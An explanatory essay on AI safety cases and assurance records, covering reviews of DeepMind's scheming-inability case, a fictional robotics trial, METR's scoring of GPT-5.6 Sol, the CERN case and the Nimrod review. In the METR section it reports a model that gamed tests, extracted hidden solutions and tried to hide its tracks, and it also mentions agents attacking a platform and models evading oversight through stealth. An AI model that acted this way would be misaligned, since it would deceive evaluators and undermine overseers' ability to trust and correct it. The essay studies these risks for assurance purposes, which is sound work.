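In the stealth branch, two moderately supported claims lead to a weakly supported conclusion. Under a weakest-link rule, the conclusion would also have been moderately supported. The reviewers instead let the doubts accumulate, much as they would under the product rule.

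They said they did not use numbers because the likelihoods would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlap, and precise arithmetic would not settle the main dispute. That dispute is about whether the tests measure the right ability and whether the results carry over to real use.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to realise that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. A model could fail one of the others, a long strategic task, just because it was bad at planning. An assessor who multiplied 16 likelihood ratios together, one for each test, would have greatly overstated the evidence.

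The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the tests from several angles, but they said the results "were not directly useful". The team followed Bloomfield and Rushby in assessing soundness before assigning numbers, so they did not estimate confidence in the main claim. As a result, the review had no figure to compare with a later version of the case.

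### What the reviewers wanted DeepMind to write down

Several of the gaps concerned basic facts. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers supplied their own threshold. The case covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether this meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide whether to release the model, or whether it was a research exercise. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which would be harsh for a research paper. They praised DeepMind for publishing the tests and for stating its argument more openly than most developers do.

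They recommend that developers state:

- the decision that the case supports, and the exact system and setting it covers, including any tools, memory and monitoring;
- how the researchers chose the pass marks, built the human comparison and tried to detect deliberate underperformance;
- which objections remain, how much risk each leaves, and why that risk is acceptable;
- how confident the developer is in the main claim, or at least which parts of the argument are weakest;
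- what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and which changes to the model or its use would make the case out of date.

DeepMind limited its case to immediate successors of the tested models within four months. The reviewers objected that the case set no measurable trigger for a new assessment. Developers are also working to improve the planning and awareness of context that make a model useful, and those improvements could invalidate the case.

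They advise other reviewers to form their own view of the risks and the weakest evidence before reading the developer's, and to expect several rounds of questions and answers. They would also list the company as the author of a safety case, partly because criticism is harder to take when it names individual employees. Without this kind of critical review, a safety case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety".

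### A trial at an invented robotics company

DeepMind's customers have to justify using a model that somebody else built. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the parts of safety experts and decision-makers, with support from a team leader and the method's developer.

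The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's case but found three obstacles. DeepMind's claim covers use inside Google, under oversight that customers do not get with the model. Its threshold for harm is far too high for a company that could not accept a loss of more than ten million dollars. The case also had unresolved defeaters. The team concluded that DeepMind had really written a control argument, since a model needs great stealth to cause harm only where oversight is good. That seems right for the premise that harm requires stealth, but the test results are still evidence of inability.

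The team therefore wrote its own case, relying mainly on checks of the agent's code and physical limits on the robots. The main claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above ten million dollars, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The team divided this probability among the possible causes:

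| Source of harm | Highest probability allowed | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | left to a separate safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming that reaches people through the robots' code | 1 in 40,000 | worked out in most detail |
| Scheming directly against the company's own systems | not yet set | outline only |

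The team reached these figures by working down from the top of the argument, whereas assessors of the cyber-misuse argument calculated confidence by working up from the evidence. Each figure here is therefore a requirement, not an estimate. The code checks, for example, must catch a proportion E of deliberately planted harmful changes, but the team has not given E a value. All the evidence for these checks is marked "to be gathered".

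The first three figures in the table add up to exactly 1 in 10,000, which leaves nothing for scheming against the company's own systems. The team says it has not finished dividing the allowance for scheming. Three quarters of the total is allocated to causes that the team left to other safety cases.

### The missing derivation

The team listed 18 defeaters, each with its target, its standing and its severity. Some examples are:

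| Target | Objection | Standing | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim's 1 in 10,000 target | Nobody has derived the figure or assessed confidence in it | open | moderate |
| The claim that the team has found all remaining risks | Using the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee | open | high |
| The claim that an overseen agent needs great stealth to cause harm | The agent may act faster than its overseers can respond | acknowledged, unresolved | high |
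| The claim that the agent lacks both abilities | The evidence for both comes from the same kind of test | open, acknowledged | high |
| The assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people | It had no evidence, and AI systems differ in speed and output | superseded | low |

Only one of the 18, the last in this table, no longer applies. The team withdrew the assumption because nobody could measure whether it was true, and replaced it with the requirement to catch a proportion E of harmful changes. The assumption stays in the case, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers can see why it was dropped.

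The entry about the 1 in 10,000 target contains two objections. First, nobody has explained why this figure is acceptable, rather than one in a thousand or one in a million. Second, nobody has said how sure the team is that the agent meets the target. Under the worst-case formula from *Confidence*, the team would have to be more than 99.99% sure for its doubt about the claim to add less to the worst-case probability than the 1 in 10,000 figure does.

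The "moderate" rating therefore looks too mild if anyone uses the figure to approve the agent, since every lower allowance depends on it. But a reader can dispute the rating only because the team wrote the objection down. If the case had contained only the figure, 1 in 10,000 would have looked like a calculated result.

The labels for standing are also weak because people wrote them by hand and no rule connects them to the main claim. They include "open", "open, acknowledged", "acknowledged, unresolved" and "addressed, unresolved". He and Liu's LARA would probably give the main claim the status "gap", because no complete argument supports it yet.

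The main practical result was that the team went from asking whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to asking whether it should pay for more controls and evidence before deciding on deployment. This is some evidence that written objections can change what people do, though RobotCorp is an invented company and the team was testing its own method. The team made no confidence assessment because the case was too immature. It also did not run the tests it had designed to check whether decision-makers understood the case.

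Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. The safety case would list the conditions under which its claims hold, the known ways the model can fail, and test results for a particular version. They doubt that inability arguments will work for much longer for the most capable models, citing the stealth and situational awareness in a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They know of no published safety case for a model as a component that relies on the model's goals being trustworthy, so customers have to build their own controls.

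### Three values for one ability

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, sums up a model's ability in one number, the *time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this number is how long people would take to do the tasks that the model completes successfully half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

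In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, which had cheated on some of the tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to cover its tracks. Its rate of cheating was the highest recorded for any publicly tested model. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

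| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

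The standard method gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. The other two estimates are many times higher and fall outside that interval. The interval covers the uncertainty that remains once METR has decided how to count cheating, but not the much larger uncertainty about that decision. A reader who saw only the standard estimate and its interval would think that the model's ability was fairly well known. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, two models from the rival company Anthropic.

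Cheating is an undercutting objection to a success. When a model passes a task by cheating, the pass does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure treats that objection as evidence against the ability.

Likelihood ratios show how the ways of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated differ. The ratio here is the probability that the model cheats if it could have done the task honestly, divided by the probability that it cheats if it could not. Counting the attempt as a failure amounts to a ratio of zero, ignoring it to a ratio of 1, and counting it as a success to an infinite ratio. Nobody knows the real percentages, but if the model cheated on 20% of the tasks it could do honestly and 80% of those it could not, the ratio would be 0.25. Cheating would then be some evidence that the model could not do the task honestly, but far from proof.

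The right treatment of stolen answers also depends on the claim. METR's standard method, which gives no credit for them, is cautious when the claim is that a model can do a programmer's job. The same method is the least cautious way to show that a model lacks an ability, because it gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do. A developer who cited 11.3 hours as evidence that a model lacked a dangerous ability would have chosen the figure most favorable to its claim, even while following METR's usual rules.

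The attempts to hide the cheating are evidence about stealth, the ability that DeepMind's researchers tried to measure, and a time horizon cannot measure it. A written record would need separate claims about how long a task the model can do without cheating, what it can achieve by any means, and whether it hides what it has done.

### How developers word their conclusions

DeepMind worded its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro in three different ways. The summary of its paper describes the tested models as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, while the diagram uses the stronger "could not". The reviewers criticise this mismatch. The model card, a short document about the model's tests and limits, says an experimental version did not reach an *alert threshold*.

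"Almost certainly" expresses a degree of belief without a number, so one reader may take it to mean 95% and another 99.9%, just as officials disagreed about what "fair chance" meant before the Bay of Pigs. "Could not" leaves out the assessors' doubt. It also covers any kind of severe harm, while the paper's argument covers only scheming.

The model card's wording is narrower. DeepMind's safety policy names *critical capability levels*, abilities that call for a response from the company, and sets an alert threshold for each to give early warning. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the critical level either. Everyone who accepts the score gets the same verdict, but the verdict includes no reasons, and any fault in the score also affects the verdict.

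GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a conclusion can depend on the scoring method. If a policy set an alert threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, METR's standard method would put the model below it, and both alternatives would put it above. A careful developer would have to say that it *cannot rule out* that the model had reached the threshold. This wording is useful because it keeps the developer from treating a lack of evidence for an ability as evidence that the model lacks it. But the statement would be equally true if the developer thought the chance was 2% or 90%, and it doesn't explain why the inability claim failed.

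Company policies differ in what they require to support a decision about a model. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the versions in force in 2025. For misalignment, Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" that identifies the most relevant risks and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Like a safety case, this requires written reasons. At DeepMind, reaching an alert threshold led to a response plan that internal governance bodies would review. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee.

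Frontier AI developers now face legal requirements too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document on how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. A company can follow such a framework in full and still publish only its verdict, so that outsiders cannot check the reasons.

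The DeepMind reviewers say the work most similar to their own is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, including one from March 2026 on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One difference they name is that they had less contact with DeepMind than METR had with Anthropic. With more contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing descriptions of the system and its risks, instead of using part of their four person-months to reconstruct them.

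## When structured records become too large to use

The record for model M has five entries, and a reader can go through it in a minute. A safety case for a real system can contain hundreds of claims, and critics can object to each claim and to each answer.

### How fast a record grows

Suppose a case has a top claim and four levels of subclaims below it, with three subclaims supporting each claim above the lowest level. The case then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 claims. Each claim above the lowest level also needs a reasoning step to connect it to its subclaims, which adds 40 steps. If critics raise three doubts about each of these 161 claims and steps, the developer has 483 doubts to answer. One further doubt about each answer brings the total to 966.

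If every doubt is answered, the record has 2,093 entries. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. Adding a level of claims creates more work than adding a doubt about each item. A fourth doubt about each item would raise the number of doubts from 966 to 1,288, while a fifth level of claims would raise it to 2,910.

### What the CERN case cost and found

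One of the few real assurance cases with published figures is for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Its beams carry enough energy to wreck the machine, so a protection system monitors stray particles and, when there are too many, steers the beams into a block of graphite. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, describes how a doctoral student and three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company, used eliminative argumentation to build a case for this system from public documents.

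The finished case has 506 nodes, including 146 claims, 32 reasoning steps, 70 pieces of evidence and 105 defeaters, or recorded doubts. That is about 0.6 doubts for each claim or reasoning step. With three doubts for each, the case would have started with 534. Real cases stay readable partly because engineers write down far fewer doubts than a determined critic could raise.

The company's engineers consider 506 nodes a medium-sized case. Two of them had earlier reported on seven industrial cases with 14, 40, 95, 149, 257, 484 and 513 nodes, and the infusion-pump case that Jarzębowicz and Wardziński reviewed had more than 600 elements in its safety part alone. Published records for AI models are mostly prose. Anthropic's first Risk Report is 104 pages long, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong commentary, which still identifies missing sections and recommends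 a new one on "Risks Not Considered".

The CERN case took 91.9 workdays, including the time the engineers spent learning how the protection system works. They made 2,543 changes, about five for every node that remained. Viger and colleagues call this effort negligible beside the ten years it took to build the accelerator and the roughly 200 million dollars spent on the protection system. But an accelerator runs for decades, while an AI developer may replace its model within months, so the better comparison for the developer is with the time between releases. The CERN case took four people about three months, and DeepMind's scheming case covered only models released within four months.

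The team sorted the 105 defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them, and three senior CERN experts checked the sorting. The documents did not cover ten relevant defeaters in detail. Seven were risks for which the team found no adequate protection, and three were hazards that the documents did not explore. The experts confirmed that all ten were real concerns.

This is good evidence that the method leads outsiders to sensible questions, but much weaker evidence that it finds dangers the builders have missed, because CERN may know things that its public documents leave out. The team had thought several other doubts were unanswered, but the experts could explain the protection already in place.

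Viger and colleagues also calculate that the team found 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%, and raised no false ones. Of the six it missed, two were doubts that the team had wrongly dismissed as irrelevant, three were claims that the experts turned into defeaters, and one was new. The 94% probably overstates how well the method works, because the 108 include only doubts that occurred to the team or to three people reviewing the team's case, and reviewers who start from a long list may not look far beyond it. Viger and colleagues expect lower figures for less mature and less well-documented systems.

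### What goes wrong in a large record

Several people wrote the CERN case, and each knew one part of the system best. Early drafts used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for passing information from one subsystem to another, and reviewers could not tell whether the differences meant anything. The team had to agree on a list of terms and rewrite the case to match. The fault was small, but a reviewer who cannot keep 506 nodes in mind loses time on such questions, which would never arise in a case with five nodes.

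The layout causes a different problem, because most cases are trees, in which each claim has one parent. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) points out that this rigid hierarchy limits the sharing of nodes and makes it hard to cross-reference assumptions. A tree of 121 claims shows 120 connections between a claim and its parent, but it contains 7,260 pairs of claims, and both claims in any pair might depend on the same test equipment or elicitation method.

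The CERN engineers looked for such connections in regular joint sessions. One claim stated that the graphite block and its surrounding equipment would safely absorb a lost beam. That holds only if the beam has a normal density, which a different subsystem monitors, so the engineers linked the claim to that subsystem's branch. They found six such links, though nobody knows how many they missed. All six lay beneath defeaters, doubts that had made the engineers ask who was responsible for each condition.

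A large record also has no obvious stopping point. The CERN team stopped when every branch either had a supporting document or had none that the team could find, which left nine residual risks and 15 undeveloped points in the case. This rule is practical, but it makes the stopping point depend on what people happened to write down. Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter rule requires assessors to be confident that no credible doubt remains. That rule becomes harder to apply as the record grows, because readers must know what a record contains before they can notice what is missing.

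Finally, AI developers keep changing the system. Suppose a new version of a model reopens 27 of the 81 lowest claims in the example, one in each group of three. Each of the 40 claims above them rests on at least one of the 27, so an assessor has to review 67 of the 121 claims and all 40 steps again. With three doubts about each claim and step, and one about each answer, that reopens 642 of the 966 doubts. The assessor could save work by showing that many of the old answers still apply, but would have to read them first.

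### The Nimrod safety case

A large record can also fail because nobody seriously uses it. The standard example comes from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report on the aircraft lost over Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". *Normalisation of Deviance*, an article in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's finding that the safety case took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000.

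The people involved in the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave says that drawing up the safety case therefore became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", in a passage quoted in an aviation consultancy's summary, Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the military's safety cases had led to "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He said they were too long, obscurely worded, and so focused on detail that they missed the overall picture. They were also written without the people who operated the equipment, checked only that procedures had been followed, and became "shelf-ware". His earlier review had recommended calling them "Risk Cases" instead.

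Length was only one of these faults, and a shorter case by people who already believed the aircraft was safe would probably have missed the same dangers. But length made the omissions harder to see, because a thick document looks like careful work and a reader has to find the few serious hazards among hundreds of minor ones. It is unclear how common such failures are. Sujan et al. (2016) report criticism that poor safety cases contributed to accidents by encouraging tick-box compliance. They also report studies that found little evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators.

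### Greenblatt's objection and a reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects similar trouble at AI companies. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing a safety case would damage researchers' thinking because the task is to argue that a model is safe. He thinks the damage would be worse if the company would very likely go ahead even without a good case and wanted the case to make the company look as good as possible.

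He proposes that companies publish a *risk report* instead. It would contain all the significant evidence about current and near-future risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that the evidence cannot rule out. It would present the strongest arguments on both sides but would not have to state how high the risk is. Outside experts with no financial stake would review the report, along with anything the company had removed before publication.

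Greenblatt considers a serious objection to his proposal. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so if the evidence is thin, the developer cannot show that the model is safe. With a risk report, the same evidence may lead people to conclude that nobody has shown a danger. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and that criticism would not stop a release. He would still let a company include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

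Feakins and colleagues reply that he has described the misuse of a safety case. A proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what he asks for. They place his criticism within an old debate among safety engineers about "paper safety", and see it as a sign that AI researchers have not yet tied their safety cases closely enough to risk management. Their remedy includes a hazard log, a running list of the hazards a team still has to deal with. They also note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered "risk cases" and rejected them.

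The reply is right about the ideal, but Greenblatt's claim is about what companies under pressure will do. The Nimrod case came from an industry that already had the tradition Feakins and colleagues recommend, and it still failed in the way Greenblatt predicts. Neither side has measured the effect on researchers' thinking. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same evidence about a model, asking one for a safety case and the other for a risk report, and counting the planted problems each group finds.

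Neither proposal makes the record smaller. A safety case maintained from the design stage until the system goes out of use will contain more than a case written just before release, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can become long. A risk report that includes all the significant evidence could be longer still.

### Modules and templates

Engineers usually handle a large case by dividing it into parts. The CERN team gave each of the four main subsystems its own branch, written by one engineer, so the engineers could work in parallel. But there were six links between branches, which nobody could have found by reading one branch alone. Feakins and colleagues make a related objection to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case" for AI models. They argue that stages of development affect one another, so separate cases don't show the whole.

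Modules work best where an interface limits how one part can affect another, as it may between two electronic components. But a model's abilities come from all of its training, and the same ability can contribute to several harms. A developer could still write one module on elicitation and refer to it wherever a claim depends on the model having failed a test. Reviewers would then examine the method once, and they could see every claim that a fault in it would affect.

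Templates reduce the work of judging reasoning steps. Suppose the 40 steps in the example use only five kinds of inference, and two of the three doubts about each step usually concern the rule while the third concerns its use in that step. Critics who examine each rule once would then raise 10 doubts about the rules and 40 about their use, for a total of 50 instead of 120. However, a mistake in a template would affect every step that used it, so the 10 doubts about the rules deserve the most care.

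The CERN team used no established templates. Viger and colleagues explain that fewer are available for a one-of-a-kind machine than for something common such as cars. They think templates would still have helped them cite different types of document consistently. Templates for frontier AI are also scarce, because developers have published few cases to draw patterns from.

### Deciding which doubts to investigate first

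Reviewers who can't examine everything equally closely should begin where a mistake would matter most. *Sensitivity analysis* changes one input at a time and measures the effect on the result. In the cyber-misuse argument, the estimates were 48% for detection, 81% for the update and 56% for the shutdown, with a product of 21.8%. Raising detection to 95% would lift the product to 43%, compared with 37% for raising the shutdown to 95% and 26% for the update, so a reviewer with one free week should spend it on detection.

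Changing one input at a time tests only the inputs already in the calculation, so it cannot reveal a doubt that nobody recorded. It also hides shared causes. If two of the estimates relied on the same faulty monitoring data, each might look fairly unimportant by itself. Hobbs and colleagues avoided this in their railway case by doubting everything that one person had approved, but that required a record of who had approved what.

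In their 2025 study of the cyber-misuse argument, Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence, their effect on the argument's soundness, the chance that investigators will uphold them, and the effort needed to investigate them. The table applies these criteria to three invented doubts about the claim that model M cannot do the dangerous task unaided.

| Doubt | Effect on confidence | Would it make the argument unsound? | Chance of being upheld | Effort |
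|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program that scored the tests marked correct answers as failures | very large | yes | low | an afternoon |
| Extra training would have brought out the ability | large | yes | moderate | several weeks |
| The test log gives the wrong date for one series | none | no | moderate | an hour |

Checking the scoring program comes first, even though it probably works, because the check takes little effort and a fault would remove the only evidence for the claim. The extra training needs to start early because it takes weeks. The date can wait, though a reviewer who worked through the doubts in the order critics raised them might start with it.

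The rankings are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. In the same study, the panel of language models rated seven of eight defeaters about equally likely to be right, so this factor would do little to rank them. At five minutes each, rating 966 doubts would take about 80 hours, so a team would do better to rate groups of similar doubts. Someone still has to refute or accept the low-ranked doubts eventually.

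In the trial at the invented robotics company, Barrett and colleagues stopped developing a branch once they found a serious defeater against it, and changed the controls, the system or the decision instead. A team that looks for the most damaging objection early may never need to write most of the record. This is probably the best way to keep a record from growing too large, but it requires people who are willing to abandon a branch they have already written.

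### Checking and finding doubts by machine

A program can check 2,000 entries against fixed rules as easily as five. But in a system such as He and Liu's LARA, people still have to approve the formal version of each claim, so this work grows with the number of claims.

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, describes a tool that builds the case automatically. It assembles arguments from *theories*, reusable pieces of reasoning whose conditions engineers have stated formally, and adds the evidence and the relevant defeaters. Bloomfield hopes this will let reviewers concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system. He also expects automatic checks for unused evidence to help.

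These are hypotheses, and he gives reasons to doubt them. A new field may have no theories to reuse, so the tool would save no work. Frontier AI is such a field, since nobody has an established theory of what a failed test implies about a model's abilities. Checking a theory may also be as hard as reading the case.

Several groups have had language models write cases, since the models need no formal theories. Ikhwantri and Marijan compared cases written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with human-written cases for the same systems. They paired the nodes in each generated case with the most similar human ones, then checked whether GPT-4o had connected them in the same way. GPT-4o scored 0.18 on one set of cases and 0.50 on another, using a measure that counts both missing and wrong links and equals 1 for perfect agreement. There were only seven human-written cases, and newer models may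 do better.

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that GPT-4o recovers the content of a case better than its structure, because 99% of the human nodes in one set and 75% in the other were paired with a generated node. These figures may mostly reflect the size of the cases. Nodes could be paired however dissimilar they were, and the average similarity was very low, at 0.04 and 0.10 on a scale where 1 means the same. In the first set, the generated cases were larger than the human ones on average, so nearly every human node was bound to be paired. In the second, they were about 70% as large, close to the 75% of human nodes that were paired.

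The same study trained other programs on the links in human-written cases to predict which connections belonged. Given one real link and one false one, such a program would rate the real one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That might help a reviewer decide which links to check first, but it would not justify accepting a link unread.

Programs could also distinguish generated cases from human-written ones, with a score of about 0.94. This could alert reviewers to text that needs closer reading, though the test may have been easier than real use. Of the collection's 263 cases, 217 were generated. Of the 46 human-written cases, 39 came from a single drone project and used a different format from all the generated ones, so the programs may have learned to recognise the format as well as the author. Ikhwantri and Marijan stress that knowing who wrote a case does not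 settle whether its argument is sound.

Viger and colleagues think it is safer to use language models to find doubts than to write arguments. An invented piece of evidence can make people confident in a false claim, whereas an invented doubt mostly wastes the checker's time. They report that in a separate evaluation on six cases, including the CERN one, practitioners found the generated defeaters helpful and engineers identified a broader range of doubts with them. They also cite other groups whose models produced defeaters similar to those people had found.

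That is encouraging, but making useful suggestions is easier than finding the doubts that matter most, and a model that repeats doubts people already have adds little to a careful review. Its suggestions also make the record longer. If a model proposed ten doubts about each of the 161 items in the example and half were worthless, rejecting those 805 at five minutes each would take 67 hours. A model's suggestions therefore need to be ranked in the same way as everyone else's. Using a model to reject doubts is riskier than using it to raise them, because wrongly rejecting a doubt creates false confidence.

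### Records that nobody understands

Writing a good safety case used to show that somebody understood the system, because nobody could do it otherwise. Large records now take little effort to generate, and Bloomfield warns that generated cases can look coherent even when nobody involved understands the system, its assumptions or the remaining risks.

Bloomfield borrows two ideas to explain the danger. Research on programming with AI tools describes *epistemic debt*, in which people build working software faster than they learn how it works, and then have trouble when they need to correct it. Psychologists describe an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand a complicated thing until they are asked to explain it step by step. A reviewer who has read a fluent case may feel the same false confidence. The evidence for epistemic debt comes from programming, and Bloomfield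 accepts that safety work covers a wider range of disciplines. He also worries that reviewers who receive a finished case will miss the arguments and surprises through which people used to learn about a system.

Coherence by itself is therefore a poor sign of quality. Barrett and colleagues use the term *pathological coherence* for a case that is coherent because its authors left out whatever did not fit. They suggest asking whether the case excludes awkward facts, whether it admits doubts in one place and ignores them elsewhere, and whether it becomes consistent only by narrowing what it covers. A reader could ask this last question about the word "unaided" in the claim about model M. The word is legitimate, but without it the claim would no longer hold, because an outsider got M to do the task with help.

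Bloomfield's main proposal is a *Personal Understanding Statement*, in which the person who takes a decision sets out what they understand and why it is enough. Barrett and colleagues work it out as a small safety case. Its main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", on the basis of a separate document that justifies the analysis. The decision-maker has to show a grasp of four things:

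- the safety argument;
- the system and the setting in which people will use it;
- the decision and what follows if it is wrong;
- why this is the right decision to be considering, and not some alternative.

They should be able to reason through each of these, explain it in their own words, predict the effects of a change, challenge it, and say what revision would be needed.

Nobody can do this for every part of a large case, so the statement also allows *warranted deference*. The decision-maker may write that they cannot reconstruct an analysis but know what it contributes and have good grounds to trust the people who did it. A register lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on each item. For example, the manager deciding whether to release M might not know how the scoring program works, and might reasonably rely on the engineers who checked it.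 But if she doesn't know what the auditors meant by "mostly sound", she has to find out, justify relying on someone who does, or put off the decision.

The statement could easily become another form to fill in. Four subjects and five abilities already make 20 entries, and a language model could write all of them. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose tests that are harder to fake. A decision-maker might have to turn part of the formal argument into a clear story, defend the case without an AI assistant, or find the flaw in a plausible AI-generated argument.

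Nobody took these tests in the robotics trial, but writing the statements forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves. This is modest evidence for the idea. Barrett and colleagues do not settle how far deference can go. A chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers, and it is hard to say what would prove that the chief executive's trust was justified.

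### Whether a single probability avoids the problem

A probability takes up the same space however much evidence is behind it, and a busy decision-maker can read 0.84 at a glance. But the number is still hard to produce. To reach 95% overall by multiplication, each of the 161 claims and steps in the example would need about 99.97%, and somebody would have to judge whether each one justified that figure. Evidence shared between claims and doubts that nobody thought of would distort the result, just as they weaken a written record.

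A bare number also makes some of these problems harder to notice. When a developer releases a new version of its model, readers of a written record can at least see which tests the developer ran on the old version, while readers of "0.84" cannot tell whether the figure is out of date. A manager who has only the number also lacks the abilities in the understanding statement. She can repeat the number, but she cannot explain why it is not 0.6, predict how far it would fall if the audit turned out to be wrong, or say what evidence should change it.

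A single probability can save a decision-maker from reading 2,000 entries if it comes from an outside forecaster whose past estimates have scored well. The forecaster can look at the evidence and give an overall probability without rating every step, and good past scores are a better reason to defer to someone than a job title. But such scores are hard to obtain for inability claims, and the forecaster still has to learn from somebody what the testers tried, what went wrong and who objected.
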